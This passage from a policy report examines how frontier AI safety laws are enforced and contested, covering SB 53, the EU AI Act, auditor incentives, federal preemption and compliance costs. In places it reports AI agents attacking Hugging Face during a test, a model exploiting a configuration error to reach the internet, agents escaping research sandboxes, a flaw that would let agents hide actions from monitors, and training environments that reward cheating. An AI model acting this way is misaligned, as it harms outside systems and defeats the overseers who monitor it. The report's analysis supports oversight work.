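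SB 53 provides only for a fine. The Unfair Competition Law lets a judge order OpenAI to change what it does, and the state can use it without settling what an ambiguous line in a safety framework means. A prosecutor who could use either law would reasonably start with the Unfair Competition Law. If that becomes normal, SB 53 may matter mainly as a source of evidence, because it makes developers put their safety plans in writing, and a state lawyer can compare those plans with what happened.

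### When does breaking a promise count as deception?

The Unfair Competition Law also covers promises that no safety law requires. For example, a company that voluntarily promises to monitor its agents constantly, but doesn't, may have misled its customers. The state doesn't have to prove that any particular customer was misled, only that members of the public were likely to be.

What the company said makes a great difference:

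- "We monitor every test" is a statement of fact, which the state can show to be false by producing a test that nobody monitored.
- "We will hire an outside auditor by December" is a promise about the future. Failing to keep it isn't automatically deceptive, because plans change. The state would normally have to show that the company never meant to do it, or kept repeating the promise after abandoning it.
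- "We take safety seriously" is too vague to prove false.

Many voluntary commitments are of the last two kinds. The White House Accord's wording that companies "will aim to" convene a board committee, for example, would be very difficult to enforce this way. Deception law also gives companies a reason to say nothing about their safety work, since a company that says nothing can't mislead anyone about it. A law that requires disclosure, like SB 53, limits this option but doesn't eliminate it.

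Florida used the same kind of law on 1 June 2026, when it sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, under the state's Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act and several other laws, seeking up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land (2026). The case is about ChatGPT's effects on users, not tests of frontier models. It could still worry executives more than California's does, because the Florida Attorney General's Office wants the court to hold Altman personally liable, whereas OpenAI's shareholders would bear most of the cost of a corporate fine.

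The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could do much the same nationally. Section 5 of the FTC Act forbids unfair or deceptive business practices, and anyone can ask the agency to act. In October 2024, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, alleged in *In re OpenAI* (2024) that OpenAI had broken Section 5 both directly and by supplying other companies with the means to do so. EPIC asked the FTC to investigate and seek an injunction.

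The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive statement. It typically negotiates an order, often lasting 20 years, in which the company agrees to do certain things, and can then seek more than $50,000 for each violation. A broken voluntary promise can therefore lead to a binding one. Facebook agreed to an FTC privacy order in 2012, and in 2019 it paid $5 billion to settle charges that it had violated the order. That was about 9% of its revenue for the previous year, three times the highest percentage allowed under the EU's rules for general-purpose models. But the settlement came seven years after the order, which is a long time in AI, and the FTC's willingness to bring such cases depends on commissioners whom the president appoints.

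A promise can also become binding by contract. California's Attorney General had to approve OpenAI's change of corporate structure in 2025. According to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), a newsletter summarising a Politico report, he signed a binding agreement with the company that included an internal committee to review the safety and security of each model. If so, California got more specific promises from OpenAI than anything in SB 53. It could do so because OpenAI needed its approval, and the state won't often have that advantage.

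### Europe can fine a company for a bad answer

The EU's AI Office has more ways than California to find out what a developer is doing. Under the AI Act, the Commission can demand documents and information from a provider of a general-purpose model, and it can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. If it finds a serious risk, it can ask the provider to fix the problem, restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market.

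A provider that gives an incomplete or misleading answer to a formal request can be fined up to 3% of turnover, the same maximum as for breaking the main rules. If OpenAI had answered the AI Office the way California alleges it answered the subpoenas, the Commission could have fined it for the answers alone, without proving that any test was unsafe. This seems a considerably better design, because a large company's best defence is usually that outsiders don't know what happened.

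The Commission first used these powers in August 2026, when it sent out information requests. The more than 30 companies it asked about copyright and training data hadn't published a required summary of that data, which an official can check by looking at a website. It is sensible for a new regulator to start with the violation that is easiest to prove, but it's hard to predict from this how the Commission will handle a dispute over whether a cyber test was good enough.

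The Commission doesn't seem to have imposed a fine yet. That isn't surprising after three months, because it must first send the company its preliminary findings and let the company respond. The company can then challenge a fine in the EU's Court of Justice. When the Commission sets the amount, it must take into account any commitments the company made under the Code of Practice, so signing the Code could reduce a later fine.

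### Who pays the auditor?

The annual audits that Illinois will require from 2028 could help detect violations. Detection otherwise depends on employees, victims and the companies themselves. In the example of the skipped cyber test, an auditor could ask for the results for every model released that year and notice that one set was missing. A developer would then have to expect to be caught, although a $1 million fine would still be small for a firm with revenue of $20 billion.

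Auditors have a reason to be lenient when the company they are checking pays them. The incentive is unusually strong here because only five to ten firms are likely to fall under the Illinois law. If ten firms each hire one auditor, each client is a tenth of the market. Auditors may also want to sell other work to the same companies, or may already have done so. SaferAI, for example, scored a framework that it had helped G42 write.

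Financial auditing had this problem. In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing Enron and $27 million for other services to the company, and it approved accounts that turned out to be badly misleading. Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which forbade auditors to sell most other services to the companies they audit. The act also required a committee of independent directors to hire the auditor, made the lead partner rotate off the audit after five years, and set up a public body to inspect audit firms. The White House Accord includes the committee but not the other three protections.

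The best experimental evidence comes from polluting factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, where plants chose and paid the auditors who measured their emissions. For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state regulator to change this for a randomly chosen group of plants. They assigned auditors to these plants at random, paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund and had other technicians repeat some of the measurements.

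Under the old system, auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit, although the true figures were usually higher. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied, and the plants then reduced their pollution. Because the plants were chosen at random, the new system almost certainly caused the difference. But the experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show whether the central fund mattered more than the repeat measurements.

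Some of the Gujarat design would transfer well to AI. A state could collect a fee from each covered developer, assign the auditors itself and pay them from the fund. A second team could rerun a cyber test on the same model and compare the scores, much as the technicians in Gujarat did. Rechecking a judgement, such as whether the safeguards were "appropriate", would be harder, and many duties in current frameworks depend on such judgements. There may also be too few qualified auditors to assign at random.

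AB 1405, one of two California bills introduced in 2025 that deal with parts of the problem, would require auditors to enrol with a state agency before carrying out legally required audits. It would also let the public report misconduct by enrolled auditors to that agency. This would make bad auditors easier to identify, but the developer would still choose and pay its auditor.

SB 813, as introduced, would have created a voluntary system in which the Attorney General approves private bodies that certify AI models. A developer with a certified model would gain some protection in court if the model injured someone. That is a much larger reward than a good audit report, and it would give developers a strong reason to seek certification without a mandate, but also to look for the most lenient certifier. If a certifier wrongly approved a model, people injured by it would find it harder to sue.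 The system would therefore depend on the Attorney General's willingness to withdraw approval from a lax certifier, even one whose clients included the largest companies in the state.

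## How do large firms resist mandates, and why do some ask for them?

Companies can fight a mandate before it is enforced by lobbying against the bill, challenging the law in court, or pressing Congress to override the states. OpenAI has also served subpoenas on groups that campaigned for a law. Companies can also refuse to sign a voluntary code, as Meta did in Europe, or threaten to leave the jurisdiction. Yet by September 2026 OpenAI was asking for stricter rules than those it had tried to soften a year earlier.

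### How SB 1047 became SB 53

SB 1047, which California state senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024, was more demanding than any American frontier AI law that has passed since. It would have applied to models that cost at least $100 million and took 10^26 FLOP to train, and to versions that another firm had spent at least $10 million developing, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*. Developers would have had to run safety tests and be able to switch off the models they controlled. They could have faced lawsuits if a model caused critical harm, such as a serious cyberattack.

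*California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill* (Brice, 2024) describes an "intense lobbying campaign by the tech industry" against the bill. OpenAI was among the opponents, but the State Assembly passed it by 49 votes to 15. Support crossed industry and party lines. JURIST's *California governor vetoes AI regulation bill for over-breadth* (2024) notes that Elon Musk, who owned a competing AI company, backed the bill, while the Democratic congresswoman Nancy Pelosi criticised it.

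Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), he objected to using a model's cost and computation to decide whom to regulate. He argued that this could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also complained that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting.

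A year after vetoing SB 1047, Newsom signed SB 53, which uses the same 10^26 threshold and adds a revenue test that excludes even more developers. His objection to thresholds therefore can't explain why he rejected one bill and accepted the other. The bills differ much more in their duties than in their coverage. SB 53 omits SB 1047's shutdown requirement, liability for harm, and audits. Newsom could reply that thresholds matter less in a law that mainly requires disclosure, since people are unlikely to mistake disclosure for control.

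Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026) attributes Newsom's veto to the tech industry's objections, which is plausible but hard to prove. Newsom had also appointed a group of academics and industry experts, which recommended a "trust but verify" approach, and Wiener built SB 53 around its advice. Lobbying doesn't always work, since two trade groups, CTA and Chamber for Progress, fought SB 53 and lost.

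The best argument against SB 1047 was that its rules would quickly become outdated. A cyber test that is hard for today's models may be trivial for next year's, and a developer that has to keep running it wastes time it could spend on a better test. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told KQED that he had "mixed feelings" about the bill for this reason (*SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt*). Anthropic's later experience supports his concern, since its models now pass most of the quick biology tests it once relied on.

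But this is only a reason to keep particular tests out of a statute. A legislature could still require adequate testing and let an agency update the details. Anthropic asked for something like this when it endorsed SB 53, saying regulators should be able to revise the rules as the technology changes.

Regulating how AI is used, as Newsom prefers, has a bigger weakness. Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* that if developers may build a system unsafely, later restrictions on its use can't be enforced on users or on the system itself. The break-ins of 2026 are good evidence for his argument, because OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, before OpenAI had sold the more advanced model to anyone.

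### xAI goes to court

Since January 2026, California's AB 2013 has required developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data, including its sources, its approximate size, and whether it contains copyrighted or personal material. Late in 2025, xAI sued California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, to block the law. Simpson (2026), in *xAI v. Bonta*, lists claims under the First, Fifth and Fourteenth Amendments. The First and Fifth Amendment claims matter most for safety laws.

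Under the Fifth Amendment, the government can't take private property without compensation, and trade secrets can count as property. xAI argues that its choice of data gives it an advantage over rivals only while they don't know about it. A company that has published a secret can't make it secret again, even if it later wins in court. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, adds in xAI's favour that the law reaches back to models released since January 2022, so xAI may have assembled some of its data when it could reasonably expect to keep the details private.

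The main reply to xAI is that AB 2013 may not require firms to disclose any secrets. OpenAI and Anthropic have both posted summaries, and OpenAI's is especially general. If California accepts these, xAI would have to show why its own summary would reveal more. But summaries that reveal less make the law less useful to the public as well as easier to defend.

SB 53 is less exposed to this claim because it lets developers redact trade secrets. This weakens disclosure, since outsiders can't check whether a redaction was necessary.

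The First Amendment claim is more important. The Constitution protects a right to stay silent as well as a right to speak, but governments may generally require companies to disclose "purely factual" and uncontroversial information, and courts review such rules fairly leniently. xAI wants to limit this lenient standard to disclosures that prevent misleading advertising, or to speech that proposes a sale. A page about training data arguably does neither. Sokhansanj warns that this argument, if it succeeded, would threaten SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, as well as ordinary financial, environmental and health disclosures. Open Markets Institute (2026), which joined a brief supporting California, argues that basic facts about a product help consumers, researchers and policymakers, and that companies shouldn't be able to use free speech to withhold them.

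The courts have so far sided with California, but only on whether to suspend the law while the case continues. A federal district judge refused to suspend it, and xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit. The appeal judges seemed sceptical of xAI at the hearing on 18 November 2026, as Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*, reported, and they cited recent decisions upholding disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change. They had published no decision by 28 November, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*

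One of the climate rulings is less reassuring for SB 53. The Ninth Circuit let California require companies to report emissions from their own operations and the energy they buy, but temporarily blocked rules on indirect emissions and climate-related financial risk, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements*. A summary of training data is closer to a count of a company's own emissions, while a safety framework is closer to a report on climate risk because it contains judgements about which catastrophes a model might cause. California could therefore win the xAI case and still face a serious challenge to SB 53.

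#### Colorado changes its law before a ruling

xAI sued Colorado on 9 April 2026 over the state's AI Act, again on constitutional grounds, and the US Justice Department sued too. The act would have imposed duties on firms that develop or use AI for important decisions about people, such as hiring. It had never taken effect. On 14 May, five weeks after xAI sued, Governor Jared Polis signed a narrower replacement that relies mainly on notices. The privacy group EPIC complained that it removed "many important safety and testing requirements", Broadband Breakfast reported.

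No court had ruled on either lawsuit, but a company can get much of what it wants from a lawsuit without winning it. The suits may have hurried the legislature, though they probably weren't the only cause. National Law Review's *U.S. AI Law* (2026) reports that Polis expressed reservations about the original act on the day he signed it in 2024.

### Can the federal government override the states?

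Companies have a reasonable case for a single national rule. A developer normally releases the same model in every state, so fifty legislatures could each impose a different test, deadline or definition on it, and the strictest state's rules would in effect apply nationwide. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) covers a debate on 1 December at which Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), complained that some online safety laws require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal information they could use to do so. He also argued that inconsistent rules hurt small businesses most.

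State legislators introduced 1,134 AI bills in 2025 and enacted 131, according to CCIA's count in Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). CCIA estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035, but $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue its economist expects from faster AI adoption. The estimate therefore depends mostly on his guess about adoption.

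The three state frontier safety laws are a poor example of conflicting state rules because they cover nearly the same firms in nearly the same words. New York and Illinois set a shorter deadline than California for reporting most incidents, but a developer that reports within their 72 hours can meet all three deadlines. Differences like these cost money, but firms can still obey every law.

#### The executive order and its limits

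In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. On 11 December 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which directed the Attorney General to create a task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of a federal broadband programme.

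Alan Butler, who runs EPIC, argues that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws. The order's methods suggest he is right, because lawsuits and the loss of grants pressure states without cancelling their laws. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission went further and proposed a statement that federal rules implicitly override conflicting laws like Colorado's. EPIC replied that the agency had no power to do that either.

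Political pressure can be enough to stop a mandate. Utah's HB 286, written by Republican Doug Fiefia, would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. It cleared a House committee without dissent, but on 12 February 2026 the White House told the state senate's leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which then died in the senate. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) also reports that Fiefia later defeated a sitting state senator in a primary by 69.5% to 30.5%.

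#### The bills in Congress

Only Congress can clearly settle the matter. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a bipartisan House draft in June 2026 proposed overriding state laws for three years, and that a safety group complained it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. On 16 June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter opposing a three-year freeze, which they predicted the industry would use in court to attack state measures. Fiefia, a signatory, later objected that "three years is a lifetime in AI". If rules become outdated as quickly as developers say, it is hard to justify stopping states from writing new ones.

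The leading bill is now the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced on 23 July. It covers developers that train models using more than 10^26 FLOP. As introduced, it would stop states from adding new duties for AI developers on transparency about risks, outside audits and incident reporting. Those duties make up almost all of California's and Illinois's AI safety laws. The bill would not affect state rules that protect children or laws that apply to every business.

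By mid-September, eleven AI bills had cleared committee but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Democrats won both chambers in November. Trahan is rewriting her bill so that federal rules would set a minimum, replacing weaker state laws and leaving stronger ones in place. Obernolte hasn't signed on to the changes (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Fiefia doubts that Congress can pass a comprehensive law within a year, and Butler doesn't expect one either. Companies that wanted to escape state laws may end up having to follow both state and federal law.

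### Subpoenas for the campaigners

In October 2025, Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, said that a sheriff had come to his home to serve a subpoena from OpenAI. Encode had helped draft SB 53 and criticised OpenAI's plan to become a for-profit company. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*, the company demanded Calvin's communications about SB 53 with California lawmakers, students and former OpenAI employees. It also asked who funded Encode and whether it had any contact with Musk. The Midas Project received a nearly identical subpoena.

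Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said the subpoenas were part of the company's legal fight with Musk. Encode had taken Musk's side in that case, and OpenAI wanted to find out whether the group had ties to competitors. Kwon also said that using a sheriff to deliver a subpoena was normal and that OpenAI hadn't sued anyone at Encode.

This explains the questions about money and Musk fairly well. Musk had supported SB 1047, so it wasn't absurd to wonder whether he was behind its successor, although Calvin denies that Musk had any role in SB 53 or Encode. The explanation fits the other demands less well. OpenAI could have asked who paid for the campaign without asking for a campaigner's correspondence with legislators about a bill that would regulate OpenAI. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, said he would happily have answered the question about Musk. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's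 head of mission alignment, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great".

The subpoenas don't appear to have changed SB 53, and four months later the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaching it over GPT-5.3-Codex. But the law relies heavily on watchdog groups to notice violations, and a small group that has to pay lawyers to handle a subpoena has less time to read system cards, whatever OpenAI's motive was.

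### Why Anthropic and OpenAI support mandates

The two companies started far apart, but their positions have moved closer together. Both are now spending heavily on state legislation through lobbyists and rival political funds, according to *The State AI Law War* (Tokmakov, 2026), a lawyer's commentary based partly on Politico's reporting.

| Measure | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047, 2024 | "Mixed feelings", according to Amodei | Opposed |
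| California SB 53, 2025 | Endorsed before it passed | Asked for changes; backed it after Newsom signed it |
| New York RAISE Act | Backed | Urged the governor to match California's law; backs the result |
| Illinois SB 315, 2026 | Backed | Backed |
| Massachusetts audit proposal, 2026 | Backed | Backs independent audits |
| Federal rules | Wants mandatory testing | Wants mandatory testing, outside assessment and incident reports |

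In its August 2025 *Letter to Governor Newsom on harmonized regulation*, OpenAI asked California to treat a developer as compliant with SB 53 if it had signed the EU's Code of Practice or a safety agreement with a US federal agency. Calvin called this an attempt to "gut" the bill, while Kwon called it a comment on harmonisation. OpenAI was an early partner of the federal agency and had announced that it would sign the Code, so the change would have let it comply with SB 53 while doing little new. Calvin's description seems more accurate, at least on public access to information, because a federal testing agreement doesn't require a company to publish a framework. The enacted law adopted only a small part of the proposal, allowing a federal substitute for incident reporting.

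#### Real concern after the incidents

The timing of OpenAI's next request suggests that the break-ins influenced it. On 21 August 2026, weeks after the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or testing. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that the attack had triggered no disclosure duty, so the proposal addressed a real gap. It would also have imposed new monitoring duties on OpenAI. In September, OpenAI announced its call for national rules in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026), which added that developers should promptly notify any organisation whose systems their models break into. Lehane said the company had reconsidered some bills after the recent jump in capabilities and had begun building its own system for monitoring and reporting. Starting that work before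 the law required it is some evidence of sincerity.

Still, incidents can't be the whole explanation. In early June, before the attack, OpenAI published a plan for federal legislation that built on the three state laws. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, ten months before it disclosed any break-ins. Both companies were also preparing to sell shares to the public when OpenAI made its September call (The Star, *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*, 2026), so they had a good reason to look responsible. Lawmakers were likely to respond to the break-ins anyway, and asking for a rule gave OpenAI a chance to influence its content.

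#### One rule for everyone

OpenAI's record best fits a wish for uniform rules, which would explain why the company asked California to accept European and federal commitments and urged New York not to go beyond California. Its policy chief, Chris Lehane, calls the strategy "reverse federalism", in which similar state laws form a national standard that Congress can later adopt. Calvin thinks this is just "normal federalism". Uniformity has sometimes also meant a weaker law. The RAISE Act that New York adopted has much lower maximum penalties than the version the legislature first passed, though OpenAI was only one of many participants in that negotiation.

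The wish for uniform rules doesn't explain why OpenAI backed Illinois's audits, which go further than California's or New York's rules. It also doesn't fit Anthropic, which prefers federal rules in principle but supports states going further than one another. Anthropic's head of state policy, Cesar Fernandez, told Politico that transparency and self-reporting were no longer enough. A firm that expects to be more careful than its rivals has reason to want a rule that binds them too, and it gains more from a strict rule than from one that is only uniform. Anthropic made nearly this argument for SB 53 when it warned that competition could push developers to cut back their safety programmes.

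#### An advantage over smaller rivals

The laws these companies supported don't fit well with a common suspicion among critics of regulation that large firms want rules because their smaller competitors can't afford them. SB 53 spares smaller firms its heavier duties, and Anthropic praised the exemption for start-ups. Lehane wants federal rules for a "handful" of laboratories and says the rules shouldn't be used to restrict open-weight models. Lobbying for a lower threshold would have been the obvious way to burden small rivals, and there is no sign that either company did so.

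Mandates more plausibly give some large developers an advantage over others. Anthropic said SB 53 would formalise what it and several other leading companies already did, so they had little to change, while a company with thinner safety documents, such as xAI, had more to do. A weak federal law could also protect the leaders from stronger laws. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* points out that the federal evaluator in OpenAI's June plan couldn't block a model's release. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, wrote in the Guardian that some of the companies now asking for regulation were trying to overturn most state AI laws less than a year earlier.

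Companies' positions on the rewritten FRONTIER Act would be better evidence of these motives than their blog posts. The bill would set a federal floor, so developers would have to meet a national minimum and any stricter state law. A company that mainly wants one rule can be expected to oppose it, while one that mainly wants stronger safeguards has little reason to.

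## What do mandates cost in money, capacity and staff?

The paperwork that safety laws require seems to be cheap for a large AI developer, with most published estimates below $2 million a year or per model. Work that slows training or takes engineers away from products costs far more, and the estimates mostly leave it out. Firms also warn that mandates will drive away products, investment and good staff. The best measurements of staff losses come from a very different kind of rule, the vaccination mandates of 2021.

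### What does the paperwork cost?

The *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* gives the most detailed cost estimate for general-purpose models. The Future Society, an AI governance nonprofit, published it in December 2023, while EU negotiators were still debating how strictly to regulate such models. It estimates the cost of complying with the European Parliament's draft, the most demanding version under consideration. That draft would have required developers to evaluate each model with help from independent experts, write technical documentation and run a quality management system.

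The estimate has three parts. For internal evaluation, it assumes five extra staff for three months at San Francisco pay: two researchers at €424,906 a year and three legal or operations staff at €200,000. This costs about €362,500 for a model trained with 10^24 FLOP, and the work takes a third longer for each tenfold increase in computation. External evaluation costs between €101,162 and €410,201, depending on the model, and includes a second attempt because the model failed the first. Documentation and quality management cost a flat €360,000.

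| Computation used in training | Investment in the model | Cost of complying | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | €61 million | €0.8 million | 1.34% |
| 10^25 FLOP | €234 million | €1.0 million | 0.42% |
| GPT-4 (about 2 × 10^25 FLOP) | €457 million | €1.0 million | 0.22% |
| 10^26 FLOP | €1,993 million | €1.4 million | 0.07% |

The investment in the largest model is 33 times that in the smallest, but the cost of complying is only about 70% higher. Most of the compliance work is the same regardless of model size, so it is a much smaller burden for a large firm. The Act as passed reserves its strictest duties for models above 10^25 FLOP, so they do not apply to the model in the most expensive row.

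These shares are probably too low, because the Future Society assigns the full price of the chips to one model, while a developer would use them to train several. If only a tenth of the hardware cost were assigned to the largest model, compliance would still take only about 0.6% of the total. The price of external evaluation is a guess, since academics and nonprofits did most of that work in 2023 and there was hardly a market for it. The Future Society wanted stricter rules and used its result to argue for them, but its estimate would have to be wrong by a factor of ten or more to change the conclusion for the largest developers.

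Other estimates put the percentage much higher. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) repeats a 2021 estimate that the AI Act could account for up to 17% of the cost of an AI system. The European Commission estimated that the Act would add 6–10% to investment in high-risk systems, such as those used for hiring or credit decisions, according to *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022). The Commission's original 2021 draft had no duties for general-purpose models, so neither percentage describes what OpenAI or Google would pay to release one. They are more relevant to a firm that builds a single hiring tool. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* cites compliance costs of up to €400,000 for some kinds of system, which would be a fifth of the cost of a €2 million project.

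#### American estimates

In 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed, but never adopted, a rule requiring developers of the most powerful AI models to report to it every quarter. It expected the reporting to take a total of 5,000 hours a year across at most 15 firms. Rinehart (2025), in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, divides that total by 15 to get 333 hours per firm. If the rule covered five firms, the same total would be 1,000 hours each.

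Three trade groups told the department that 5,000 hours was far too low. The head of a crypto payments company put the cost at between $570,000 and $815,500 a year per firm. The department's estimate implies 333 hours per firm, which would cost about $33,500 at $100.61 an hour, the rate for lawyers in California's official estimates for its privacy rules. The executive's lowest figure is about 17 times that. Official estimates of paperwork have a poor record. Rinehart cites a government review in which one was too low by as much as $270 million and another was too high by more than 12 million hours.

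Rinehart used a different method for New York's RAISE Act in *Why New York’s New AI Legislation Is Problematic* (2025). He asked leading chatbots to read the bill and estimate how many hours a frontier developer would need to comply. Their estimates ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours for the first year and from 280 to 1,600 hours for each later year. At the same lawyers' rate, the first year would cost between $108,000 and $283,000.

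There is no good reason to think chatbots can accurately estimate how long this work takes, and Rinehart calls his earlier estimates of this kind "heroic". The version of the bill he tested also required regular outside audits, which the final law does not. *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, a note by the law firm Morrison Foerster, reports that the amendment left the core transparency duties largely intact but narrowed the group of developers with additional obligations. There seems to be no similar estimate for California's SB 53.

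Still, even the highest estimate from Rinehart, who criticizes the RAISE Act and thinks its supporters play down its cost, is under 0.06% of revenue for a developer with $500 million in revenue. At that cost, probably few developers would hold back their growth to avoid the law. The earlier example of a developer near the $500 million threshold assumed that the heavier duties cost $5 million a year. If they cost $283,000 and the developer keeps 20% of extra revenue as profit, it would gain by staying under the threshold only if its revenue would otherwise be between $500 million and about $501.4 million.

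The combined cost of complying with several laws can be less than the sum of their separate costs, because one document can serve for more than one law, as OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework does for California and Europe.

#### What the estimates leave out

Some compliance costs are not labelled as compliance in a company's accounts. *Compliance Costs of AI Technology Commercialization* (2023) points out that when engineers pause product development to answer regulators' technical questions, their pay still counts as research and development. The paper is about start-ups, but the same is presumably true at large firms. The paper also counts delay as a cost, because a product waiting for a regulator earns nothing.

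A more demanding mandate would cost more than any of these figures. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) considers requiring developers to write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a model is safe enough for a particular use. It argues that the few companies that can afford to train frontier models can also afford this. That is plausible for the writing, but developers may also have to stop work on the model until they have good enough evidence.

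### How much capacity did safety work take in 2026?

The best evidence on this larger cost comes from measures that OpenAI and Anthropic took without any law requiring them.

AI developers train models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks in software environments and gets a reward for success. A badly built environment can teach a model to cheat. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company was building environments faster than it could vet them, because a person had to settle every case that its automated checks flagged. In April it froze all changes to the environments for about a month. It flagged problems in more than 10% of them and reinstated those only after fixing them.

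*Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* predicts that human checking will become too slow for AI systems, however much a firm spends on it. Anthropic's experience is an early example. Automating the checks helped only partly, because some of Anthropic's reviewers wrongly dismissed what the software had flagged.

Also in April, Anthropic told all its staff to prioritize security, even over research where necessary. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Some researchers left model training to work on safeguards, and the product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its usual work, and most had done so by early summer. Fortune (2026) mentions the move in an article about the summer's hacks, but the move started almost four months before Anthropic disclosed any hacks.

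If the 150 engineers each spent about 500 hours on this over three months, the total was about 75,000 hours, or 27 times the chatbots' highest estimate for a developer's first year under the RAISE Act. At the top salary in the Future Society's estimate, their pay would have been about €16 million, not counting the researchers' pay or the value of the features that were not built.

These numbers reflect what one developer thought its own security was worth, not the cost of a mandate. SB 53 requires developers to describe how they secure their models, and a description costs about as much as the estimates above suggest. A law requiring every developer to reach a particular level of security would require something closer to Anthropic's effort. Even that might not be enough, because Anthropic says its spring effort failed to cover evaluations, especially those run by outside organisations, where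 its models gained access to other people's systems.

#### The pauses after the break-ins

After the break-ins came to light in July, Anthropic stopped external cyber evaluations of its unreleased models until it had new safeguards in place. It also paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. Most had restarted by the end of August, but some were still awaiting human review.

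OpenAI stopped more of its work. In its 18 August post *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, the company gave two reasons for slowing down: the attack on Hugging Face and early evidence that its next model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level for cyberattacks in its Preparedness Framework. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety. Axios put the pause at two weeks for the training that prepares OpenAI's latest models for release.

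In September a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited access to the internet, and OpenAI paused again. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that this second pause lasted 11 days. On 1 October OpenAI restarted both reinforcement learning on its frontier models and internal use of them. Stopping internal use may have been the more expensive part, since developers now rely on their best models for much of their work.

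The two pauses add up to about 25 days, although neither stopped everything. The earlier example of a skipped cyber test assumed that a delayed launch costs a developer 5% of its revenue for as long as the delay lasts. On that assumption, a firm with revenue of $20 billion a year would lose about $68 million over 25 days, about 240 times the highest RAISE Act estimate. The real loss was probably smaller, because a pause in training doesn't delay a launch day for day and a company can use idle chips to serve customers.

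The September pause also helped OpenAI find security flaws. The company had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research systems, and they found previously unknown flaws that let them escape, move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI fixed these before it resumed training. One was in Brotli, a data compression tool that many websites depend on, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). In a separate review earlier in the year, the evaluators METR and Redwood Research found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI says it has fixed the flaws affecting its safeguards, but the evaluators have not verified this.

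Some of the slowdown looks permanent. OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) that it now requires safety cases, stronger evidence of good behaviour during training, and a safety review before a model moves to each new stage. It accepted that these requirements "slow the pace of model releases".

The cost of a pause also depends on whether rivals pause. In the two-firm game, a firm that complied alone paid 10 for safety and lost 20 in market share. If a mandate had bound both firms, each would have paid only the 10. Anthropic similarly distinguishes pacing inside one company from pacing across the industry, and calls for a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism" for the second. The pauses of 2026 are therefore a poor guide to what the same pause would cost if the law required it of every firm. They may overstate the cost in lost customers, but they were also short,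 and nobody has tried a pause that lasted a year.

### Do firms withhold products or leave?

In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would stop operating in Europe if it couldn't comply with the AI Act. Two days later he said it had no plans to leave.

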